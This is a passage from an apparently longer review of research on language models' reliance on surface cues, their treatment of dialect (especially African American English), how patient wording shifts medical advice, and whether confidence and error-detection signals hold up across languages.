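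The same surface cues work in many datasets. If the answer is often near the question's words in both the training and the test data, a model that relies on that cue will score better on both. Good accuracy in an unfamiliar subject area therefore does not prove that a model has understood the questions. But the results for TriviaQA show that a dataset that encourages reliance on cues when used for training can still be good at revealing it when used for testing. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear explanation for this difference.

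Statistical corrections can also miss a cue. Someone with no graded answers in a dialect might estimate a model's accuracy from graded answers in the standard language, giving more weight to those that resemble the dialect. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that such methods measure resemblance using the model's internal representation of the text. If the model represents a false friend the same way as the word it resembles, the correction can't detect the difference, and the estimate may be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues propose calculating a worst case instead, based on how strong the missing information might plausibly be.

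### Removing the cue from the text

A cue can correlate with a label in the training data without the model using it. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs containing "never", but a model may not have learnt to respond to the word. The most direct test is to remove the cue, keep the meaning and see whether the answer changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this procedure. A language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes possible cues in the form of short computer programs, each of which returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data discard cues that don't reliably predict a label. For the cues that remain, GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the cue. An edit might turn "He never left the house" into "He stayed in the house". The program confirms that the cue is gone,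 and a second language model checks that the right answer hasn't changed. The effect of the cue is then

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one that the cue predicts. If the probability falls clearly and consistently over many edits, the classifier was using the cue.

The method found ten cues in MNLI, including three forms of word overlap. BERT used nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar model with much more extensive pre-training, used only six. One cue that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten had no reliable effect on either model. In film reviews, individual words predicted the verdict well, but none of the 13 cues the researchers could test had a significant effect on BERT. This makes sense, because replacing one negative word with another leaves the review negative, and a competent model still classifies it as negative.

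Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that 94 left the right answer unchanged. But every edit changes something besides the cue, and when a text contained several cues, the method removed them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper bound on what any one cue contributes.

When the cues are known, models can be trained to rely on them less. The most successful method for natural language inference trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the cues, so that learning the same cues did less to reduce the training loss. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa reached 74% on HANS without such training and about 79% with it.

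BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the same examples, with the same misleading regularities, but RoBERTa had more pre-training and relied less on overlap. By analogy, a model might rely more on overlap in a language it has seen little text in. The analogy is loose, since the two models differ in other ways and both comparisons are in English. It also fails for a different kind of cue. When the models had to recognise toxic comments, RoBERTa's lowest accuracy on comments mentioning a particular social group was 56%, slightly below BERT's 59%. More pre-training doesn't help if the training text links a group with abuse, and features of a dialect can become cues about the speaker in a similar way.

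Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, estimate which words most influenced a model's answer, use a language model to weaken those words or add distracting ones, and record whether the answer changes. This method produced 2.3 times as many confirmed failures as simpler ways of altering the text. The tested models, which had at most half a billion parameters, relied too much on names and formatting.

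Some of those failures may be correct responses. In one example, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model could reasonably stop calling the review positive. However, human judges found that most of the variants that passed the automatic checks had kept their label. The method also rejects any variant to which a language model assigns a much lower probability than the original, because an error on strange wording might be caused by the strangeness rather than a cue. The remaining failures occur in fairly ordinary English, which again indicates that reliance on cues doesn't depend on unfamiliar wording.

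Applying either method to a rare language would require one model that can edit text in that language without changing its meaning, and another that can check whether the meaning is unchanged. Even in English, the checker that Ravuru and Srivastava chose agreed with the majority of human judges on only 80% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left Amharic and Hausa out of their study because models handle them poorly, and the same problem could arise here. For dialects close to a standard language, people who speak both could write the edits by hand.

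## Dialect, slang and typing errors

Most of the words in an English dialect have usually appeared in a language model's training data, so the model can often work out the meaning. Its errors are then harder to notice than a translation about the wrong subject, and some of them are systematic. Random errors in judging the tone of posts roughly cancel out over a thousand posts, but if a model judges posts in one dialect too harshly more often than too kindly, the errors add up, and neither repeated runs nor a larger sample will remove the bias.

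### Sentiment labels that change with the dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how often a model's judgement depends on dialect. African American English (AAE) is a variety with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. Its features include habitual "be" ("he be working" means that he works regularly) and negative concord, which marks a single negation more than once ("ain't nobody"). The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 real tweets into standard American English and then back into AAE. Six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled all three versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

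If the standard version gets a different label, the translation may have changed the meaning. The paper's main measure, conditional dialect group invariance (cDGI), is meant to exclude such cases:

cDGI = P(original and standard version get the same label | original and back-translation get the same label).

The researchers calculated it only for posts with a back-translation that native speakers of AAE had judged natural. The last column below is estimated from the two before it.

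| Model | Original and standard version agree | All three versions agree | cDGI | Original and back-translation agree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 84% | 87% | 97% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81% | 79% | 83% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 80% | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 78% | 76% | 79% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 49% | 30% | 58% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 28% | 53% | 53% |

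The paper concludes that the label depends on the dialect for 13–48% of these stable posts. This is too strong for the last two models, which changed their label for about half of the posts even when both versions were in AAE. Requiring two labels to match doesn't remove the noise from the third. A model that ignored dialect and picked one of the three labels at random would have a cDGI of 33%.

The other four models changed their label for 15–22% of posts when the dialect changed, but for only about 3–8% when it didn't, which is much better evidence that dialect has an effect. However, translation into standard English probably changes more words than the round trip does, so part of the difference may come from the amount of rewording.

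cDGI doesn't show whether the changes lean in one direction. The paper's quality checks give some indication, because a separate, small sentiment classifier also labelled all the posts. It called 3,392 of the originals positive, compared with 4,440 of the standard versions. Of the 3,245 posts that got different labels, two thirds got the more negative one in AAE. With random errors, the split would be about even. The translator may have softened some posts, though, and the paper reports no such breakdown for the six larger models.

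### Silent correction to standard English

The researchers also split each post in two and measured which second half a model assigned a higher probability after the first. After the AAE opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room".

One of the measures was perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

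for a continuation of n tokens. It is low when the model expected the text. All six models had lower perplexity on standard continuations than on AAE ones, even after an AAE opening. But this is not purely a preference for the standard. AAE has no fixed spelling, so a writer might put "Imma", "I'ma" or "finna", and the probability of continuing in AAE is divided among the variants. Even an ideal predictor that knew the writer would stay in AAE could find each particular spelling improbable.

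In a multiple-choice test, the models picked the better of two continuations, one in AAE and one in standard English. The more informative measure is how much the opening changes their choice.

| Share choosing the AAE continuation | After a standard opening | After an AAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 33.8% | 63.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Phi-4 | 20.9% | 40.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 20.1% | 30.4% |
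| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 50.6% | 50.5% |

Five of the six models adapted to the dialect to some extent, but four still chose standard English more than half the time after an AAE opening. These percentages vary with where the posts are cut and which posts are used. When the researchers cut every post at its midpoint instead, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 60.1% of the time. They explain that a different cut can leave missing or repeated words where the two halves meet, which makes the mismatched option ungrammatical. Gemma 3's figure was only 42.9% on the posts set aside for a later experiment, so the model may not be a real exception.

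In every model, the preference for standard English was strongest for negative concord, ahead of features such as habitual "be". This preference matters most in a tool that completes or edits a person's writing, because the tool replaces their way of speaking without notifying them.

### Steering a model towards the dialect

The proposed remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal numbers while it runs and needs no further training. The researchers first recorded those numbers for 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard openings. The average difference at each layer gave them a "dialect direction". To find the layers that mattered, they added noise to the AAE words, restored the original numbers one layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration moved the model towards the AAE continuation. They kept the best four layers. In use, the program changes the numbers h at each of these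 layers to

h′ = h + βwv,

where v is the dialect direction, w is larger for the more important layers, and β sets the overall strength.

Steering raised the share of AAE continuations chosen after AAE openings by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Fine-tuning on matching continuations raised it by only 6 to 12 points. Choices after standard openings changed by less than three points. The sentiment labels for the AAE and standard versions also agreed more often, with agreement rising from 74% to 86% for Phi-4. The main side effect was a 19% rise in Phi-3's perplexity on standard text.

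Three native speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 10%. They rated the steered text as exaggerated in 5% of cases and the ordinary text in 35%. All three speakers were members of the research team. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves.

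### Recognising a dialect without using it

A model could default to standard English because it doesn't recognise the dialect. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested recognition and use separately. They took 100 five-turn extracts from recorded interviews between AAE speakers who knew each other well. The models' first task was to detect whether each extract contained any of five grammatical features, such as habitual "be" or a missing "is" ("she fun"). Their second was to write the next turn from a short description of its content, 50 times per extract, with instructions that didn't mention dialect.

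| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Written turns with at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 7.5% |
| Speakers' real next turns | – | – | – | 14% |

The models missed very few features of African American English (AAE). Their mistakes were mostly false alarms, especially for verbs without the third-person "-s". When the two models without reasoning said this feature was present, they were right less than a quarter of the time. Reasoning greatly improved recognition but was associated with the least use of AAE, so failure to recognise the dialect can't be the main reason the models replied in standard English.

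The human figure rests on 14 turns out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%. An automatic classifier counted the features in both the human and the model turns, and it misses some. Still, asking the model again would rarely have changed the result. With reasoning, Gemini produced no detectable AAE in any of its 50 attempts for 63 of the 100 extracts.

A chatbot that replies in standard English to a user writing in African American English (AAE) isn't necessarily making an error. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a finding that AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably as the chatbots used more features of AAE. They also cite evidence that telling a model to match a user's dialect reduces its comprehension and increases stereotyping. A chatbot that understands AAE and answers in standard English may serve many users better than one that imitates their dialect badly.

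### Why synthetic dialect can understate the effects

Many dialect tests use rules to insert features such as habitual "be" into standard English sentences. This makes it easy to create thousands of matched pairs, but the rest of each sentence keeps its standard vocabulary, spelling and word order, so a model can rely on the familiar parts. Fangru Lin and colleagues (2025) had speakers of African American English (AAE) rewrite about 1,200 reasoning problems. De Timmerman and colleagues report that inserting features by rule lowered performance on such problems considerably less than the human rewriting did.

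Language models have different problems when they write the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared texts from three small and mid-sized models with interviews and tweets by speakers of African American English. Per 10,000 sentences, the speakers in the interviews used negative concord about 515 times, while the models used it between 23 and 231 times. But two of the models used "ain't" more often than the speakers did (254 and 159 times, against 85). The life stories the models wrote also repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs, and basketball as an escape.

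The interview prompt described an African American speaker but included no instruction to use the dialect, which may explain some of the shortfall. When the tweet prompt included an explicit instruction, Gemma 2 used habitual "be" nearly as often as people did (36 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 44), but it left out "is" and "are" much less often (98 times, compared with 255). Model-written dialect can therefore be too close to standard English or a caricature, depending on the feature. A test that uses it could understate the effect of real dialect, or measure a reaction to stereotypes instead.

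### Treatment advice and the wording of a message

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a patient writes changes the medical advice a model gives. The researchers started with 61 questions from cancer patients, which came with GPT-4's summaries of their records, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered the wording or formatting without changing the medical facts. "I've developed a rash" became "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colourful version and "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain one. For typing errors, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, producing words such as "feWw" and "gshould".

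Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered each message three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer recommended that the patient manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a lab test. They then subtracted the usual variation between runs. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

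| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Less care when a clinician advised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every alteration changed some of the advice, but not always in the same direction. If the first two columns are both shares of all recommendations, as the paper's definitions indicate, the difference between them is the share that changed to more care. Colourful wording moved 6.5% of recommendations towards less care and 6.4% towards more. With typing errors, most changes were towards more care, and the one-point shift towards less care was not statistically significant. Lower-case text was the only alteration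 for which nearly all of the extra changes favoured staying at home.

Changes in advice about visiting a clinic tended more clearly towards less care. For all seven alterations in the table, more than half of the extra changes were towards telling the patient not to come in. Altering white space, for example, increased such changes by 4.0 points but all changes by only 0.9, which implies that changes in the opposite direction became rarer. White space may not have been the only thing altered, though, because in the paper's printed example the word "male" appears twice in the middle of a female patient's message.

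MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (2025) reported a 7–9% increase in advice to self-manage. In the paper by Gourabathina and colleagues, a figure of that size describes changes in both directions, and the increase in changes towards self-management is about 5%. They say they set out to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably occur. They also found no change in overall accuracy on these messages, as would be expected if errors in opposite directions offset each other. The direction of the errors still matters, because one patient's unnecessary appointment doesn't help another who is wrongly told to stay at home.

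The same models also diagnosed patients from case descriptions and simulated conversations. Their accuracy in these tests fell by five to nine points, depending on the alteration and the format. Typing errors lowered it by about seven points.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, added answers from 36 medical students. On yes-or-no questions, the models almost never recommended managing at home, while the students did so about 37 percentage points more often. A model can therefore be more cautious than people overall and still become less cautious when a message has unusual wording.

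The follow-up concludes that gender and style changes affect models more than clinicians. Its evidence is mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original message predicts the decision on the altered one. The score is limited by how much the decisions vary from case to case. A model that answers "yes" in 2% of cases can score at most 0.14 bits, even if the alterations never change its answers, while a clinician who answers "yes" in 40% can score up to 0.97. A low score may therefore mean only that a model gave nearly every case the same answer.

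### Dialect as a cue about the speaker

A model may understand a message and still answer differently because the wording suggests who wrote it. In matched-guise experiments, which date from around 1960, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave the models texts in African American English or standard English, without mentioning race, and asked for predictions about the writers.

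In one version, the standard texts were translations of the AAE ones, so the two had the same meaning and differed only in form. In the other, the texts also differed in meaning, which is closer to how people meet a dialect in practice but makes the effect of form harder to isolate. The models made prejudiced judgements about AAE speakers, even when developers had reduced the models' open racial bias. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model not to express prejudice about a group named in the prompt without removing its response to that group's way of writing.

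There is evidence that later training can teach models to rely on the same cue. Mire and colleagues (2025), cited by De Timmerman and colleagues, found that reward models score responses in AAE lower and steer conversations towards standard English. But these scores concern the quality of texts, and the 2026 audit concerns their sentiment, so neither shows whether current models would still recommend worse jobs for AAE speakers or judge them more likely to be criminals.

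A cue about the speaker can affect the answer even when the model's guess about that person is wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues removed the gender markers from patients' messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. No model was right more than 60% of the time, yet the models' advice differed between patients they guessed were men and those they guessed were women. GPT-4 never advised urgent action for a cancer patient it had guessed was female. The guess may have affected the advice, or GPT-4 may have guessed "female" because the complaint seemed less urgent.

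### Misread or judged differently

A model can give the same wrong answer about a post in dialect because it misunderstands the words or because the dialect changes its judgement. In tweets in African American English (AAE), for example, "ion" can mean "I don't". If a model takes it for a charged atom, correcting for prejudice will not fix the error. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a test of models on noisy accounts by patients, notes that language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier systems but can still misunderstand unusual slang and rare dialect phrases. If a word was coined after a model's training data ended, the model can infer its meaning only from the context and the word's parts.

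An experimenter can tell the two apart by having the model restate the message in standard English before answering. If the restatement is wrong, the model has misread the message. If the restatement is right but the model's original answer was wrong, the model had access to the meaning but didn't use it properly.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had Gemini retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who speaks of family and tradition and uses metaphors for symptoms. Twelve open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, and 54.6% and 53.1% in the two patient voices. Their error rate rose by about a quarter, from 36.5% in the clinical voice to an average of 46.2% in the patient voices.

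The models answered without random sampling, and in at least one case most of them made the same mistake. A patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, in which patients typically have visual hallucinations, when given the patient's wording. The models seem to have responded to the mention of phantoms and overlooked the "not".

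Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. When each model rewrote the account as a clinical case and answered from that rewrite, the gap fell by about half, from 9.8 to 4.7 points. The models could evidently extract many of the facts that they had failed to use. Rewriting recovered 57% of the questions that the models had got right only in the clinical voice. But step-by-step reasoning recovered 41%, so some of these answers would have changed with any new procedure. Rewriting also made 20% of the previously right answers wrong.

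Rewriting doesn't fully separate misreading from judgement, because it removes the hints about the speaker along with the difficult wording. It can also add invented details. Besides differing in voice, the patients' retellings were over twice as long as the clinical ones and usually added medically relevant details, such as a home remedy. The gap was about as large for the shorter retellings as for the longer ones, and it was still 6.8 points in 84 cases where the patient's account also included the original case word for word. In those cases the models had all the original facts in clinical language, so difficulty with the patient's wording can't have been the only cause.

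## Whether warning signs of error still work

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning, because a program can then pass the question to a person or decline to answer. Developers mostly set up such warnings in English. If the model's errors are different in another language, a warning may miss errors it would catch in English, or go off for nearly every answer.

### Four signals

The simplest warning sign is the confidence a model expresses in words, such as "certainly" or "I think". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the figure was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, with the other languages in between. Across all languages, it was 39% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The Llama models' strongly worded answers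 were no more accurate than their hesitant ones, so their wording gave no useful warning in any language. A model's strongly worded answers can be wrong more often outside English even if it says "certainly" just as often, because it gets more questions wrong overall.

A second signal is the probability the model gave to the tokens it chose, or the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Researchers usually rate such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A signal no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) found that entropy scored 73% on biology questions but only 55% on maths, so even a change of subject can reduce this signal almost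 to chance.

The third signal is disagreement between repeated answers. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model the same question K times, with random sampling.
2. Have a second model compare the answers and group those that imply each other.
3. Divide the size of each group by K to get its share, pₖ.
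4. Calculate H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ over all the groups.

If a model answers a question ten times and gives 1992 six times, 1986 three times and 2001 once, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten differed. The second model, which groups the answers by meaning, also has to handle the language well. If it treats two Bangla spellings of a town as different towns, the entropy rises even though the first model named the same town each time.

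The fourth signal comes from inside the model. Researchers train a probe, like those Xiao and colleagues used for false premises, to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The probe may detect something like the signals for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

A consistent mistake can go undetected by the first three signals, because the model may give the same wrong answer in every run, in confident words and with high probability. A detector might still catch it, but only if the model's internal numbers resemble those for errors in the detector's training examples. If a model's English errors are mostly mixed-up names and its errors in a rare language mostly come from misreading the question, a detector trained in English has had few or no examples of the second kind.

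### One threshold in two languages

In a made-up example, a developer's program asks a model each question ten times and flags the most frequent answer if fewer than seven runs agree on it.

| | Familiar language | Unfamiliar language |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that agree when the answer is right | 9 | 6 |
| Runs that agree when the answer is wrong | 5 | 3 |
| Right answers in 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Answers flagged | 10, all wrong | 100, of which 70 are right |

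The threshold works perfectly in the familiar language but flags every answer in the unfamiliar one. The signal still separates right answers from wrong ones in the unfamiliar language, where a threshold of five would flag exactly the 30 wrong answers. Any threshold from six to nine works in the familiar language and any from four to six works in the unfamiliar one, so six would suit both. But a developer who tested only the familiar language would have no reason to prefer six.

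Now suppose ten of the 30 errors in the unfamiliar language are fixed mistakes that the model repeats in all ten runs. With a threshold of seven, only these ten answers pass, so every accepted answer is wrong. With a threshold of five, 80 answers pass, of which 70 are right. Any threshold that removes the fixed mistakes also removes all the right answers. The AUROC falls from 100% to 67%.

A signal can also rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. In the unfamiliar language, before adding the fixed mistakes, 70 answers have 60% agreement and are always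 right, and 30 have 30% agreement and are always wrong. If agreement counts as confidence, the calibration error is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37 points, even though agreement ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

### Detectors in five languages

Datta and colleagues also tested how well sampling-based signals and internal detectors caught the wrong answers in their five tasks, which covered simple facts, science and the humanities. Each detector was a small network that read the model's final layer at the first token of the answer. They trained it on 80% of the questions in a language and tested it on the rest.

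The internal detectors' performance fell much less than the models' accuracy. On questions about capitals, accuracy was 66% lower in Urdu than in English, while the detectors' AUROC was only 11% lower (about 70%, compared with 79%). On questions about official languages, AUROC was slightly higher in Urdu than in English. The internal detectors also outperformed semantic entropy and another sampling method in every language.

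These percentages understate how much the detectors lost, because a useless detector scores 50%, not zero. In Urdu, the detector for capitals lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing, still far less than the loss in accuracy. On the humanities exams, the detector's AUROC fell from 79% in English to about 62% in Bangla, while the models' accuracy fell from 66% to about 42%. Since guessing among four options scores 25%, both lost more than half their advantage over guessing. The detectors therefore declined less than the models' accuracy on simple facts, but not clearly so on exams.

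Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is easier than writing an answer because it is a choice between two outcomes, while writing means choosing from a whole vocabulary at every step. The entropy of Mistral 24B's predictions about capital cities rose from 0.325 in English to 1.762 in Urdu, so a threshold on token entropy set in English would probably flag far too many answers in Urdu.

The detectors failed when they had no training examples in the new language. The table shows the average AUROC on capitals for a version that uses the model's attention scores. The last row is calculated from the published percentage changes.

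| Detector trained on | German | Hindi | Bangla | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same language | 74% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| All five languages | 72% | 68% | 71% | 67% |
| English only | 63% | 54% | 56% | 52% |

The English detector performed close to chance in Hindi, Bangla and Urdu. Adding training examples in those languages restored nearly all of the lost performance, so the models did contain the information, but in a different form than in English.

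In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) had more success without such examples. They trained a detector on French answers and tested it in five other languages. With Qwen3 8B, it scored 82% on short factual questions in both French and Spanish, 73% in Polish and 70% in English. The Spanish score was only one point below that of a detector trained on Spanish. Scores tended to be lower in languages more distant from French, and English scored lower than Spanish despite being the best-covered language.

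The French detector's calibration was less predictable. On the same questions, its calibration error rose from 12 points in French to 20 in Spanish, although its ranking was just as good in Spanish. A threshold chosen in French might therefore need changing even for Spanish.

The two studies' detectors used different layers of the model. The one from Kyriakou and colleagues combined all the layers but relied mostly on the middle ones, which other research suggests are more alike across languages. The one from Datta and colleagues used only the last layer. The distance between languages also differed, since Spanish and Polish are much closer to French than Urdu is to English. No one has tried the combined-layer detector on a language that the model handles very poorly.

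*MultiHaluDet* tested error detection in Amharic using questions and answers translated from English, including the wrong answers. The test therefore contained the kinds of error that a model makes in English, and a model answering in Amharic might make other kinds.

### Confidence outside English

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using multiple-choice tests that together cover over 100 languages. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. These are some of the results on exam questions in 15 languages.

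| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66% | 57% |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82% | 73% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 65% | 56% |

AUROC was lower outside English in all eight model families, and calibration was worse in all but Olmo3, which was also badly calibrated in English. Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, had the smallest calibration gap apart from Olmo3's, but its AUROC was still nine points lower outside English.

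LLaMA3 was generally underconfident outside English, while Aya, a family of models designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Lowering a model's confidence whenever the language is unfamiliar would therefore improve Aya's calibration but worsen LLaMA3's.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. LLaMA3's error was only 8.2 points in Yoruba, compared with 25.8 in German. But it answered just 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely more than guessing among four options would achieve, and its AUROC was 58%. A model that guesses every time with 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which answers to trust.

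Zhou and colleagues then looked for better-calibrated confidence inside the models. They applied the model's final step, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities, to each earlier layer and read off the probability of the model's eventual answer. Calibration in English improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse. The researchers suggest that training centred on English adapts the last layers to English output. Averaging the better layers reduced the calibration error. They also developed a version that picks the layers separately for each language, which requires graded answers in that language and access to the model's internals.

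Fine-tuning may cause part of the problem. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on instructions mostly in well-covered languages, then tested them on exam questions in 42 languages. After one round of fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its calibration error rose from 5 points to 32. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose much less, from 2 points to 7. In Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning examples, confidence increased without any gain in accuracy. The models seem to have learnt to answer more confidently in general, whether or not they knew more.

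The study tested label smoothing as a remedy. This method lowers the correct token's target probability in each training example from 100% to slightly over 90% and spreads the rest over the other tokens. It cut Gemma's error from 32 points to 4 with almost no loss of accuracy, and it needed no examples in the rarer languages. The study covers only models with up to eight billion parameters, so the size of the benefit in current large models is unknown.

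### Why agreement can measure confidence

The agreement between a model's answers sometimes matches its accuracy, which is surprising because nobody trains models for this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation based on pre-training.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and on a certain group of questions the model gives its preferred one a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

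−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, the loss would fall to about 0.673. Pre-training should produce such an easy improvement. To make this adjustment, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

The explanation predicts that models that have only been pre-trained will be well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning can break this calibration because it rewards good responses instead of accurate probabilities. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it because the model may not be able to predict its answer before working through the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. As they had predicted, only the pre-trained models without later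 training were reliably calibrated, and only when they answered in a word or a sentence. Most people use chat models, which have had later training, so they can't rely on this calibration even in English.

The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pre-training text. If a language makes up a millionth of that text, correcting the model's confidence in it reduces the total loss by only a millionth as much as the same correction everywhere. The training signal for that correction is therefore weak, although calibration learnt in English might carry over. The explanation thus predicts that calibration is less dependable in unfamiliar language, but it does not predict whether the model will be too confident or too cautious.

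Whether agreement among a model's answers understates or overstates their accuracy would depend on how the answers change. If their distribution only flattens, as Piratla and colleagues propose, agreement falls but the majority answer is right as often as before, so agreement understates its accuracy. If the distribution shifts to a wrong answer, the model can be wrong with as much agreement as before.

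### An English threshold in 13 other languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured the practical harm of using one threshold everywhere. Their benchmark, from November 2026, covers 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of several options. A company might use one to decide whether a request is harmful or which tool a chatbot should call. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters and build on recent versions of Gemma and Qwen.

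For each model, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. They then applied that threshold to the same items in other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
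| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, so the English threshold was too lenient, the opposite of the invented example. In Tamil, 10% of the answers the models accepted were wrong, compared with 5% in English, even though they accepted fewer answers (80% compared with 85%). The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 11.6 points when the models judged whether Swahili text was safe, but on reasoning tasks the two fell together.

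A decision model always picks its most probable option, so it repeats the same errors on the same input, including the extra errors it makes outside English. Noise therefore can't explain the gap between English and other languages here, though it may still explain much of the gap in recalling obscure facts.

In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy, compared with 4.0 for those built on Gemma 4. The untuned versions differed in the same way, so the Qwen models' weakness predates the fine-tuning for decisions.

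### False statements in South African languages

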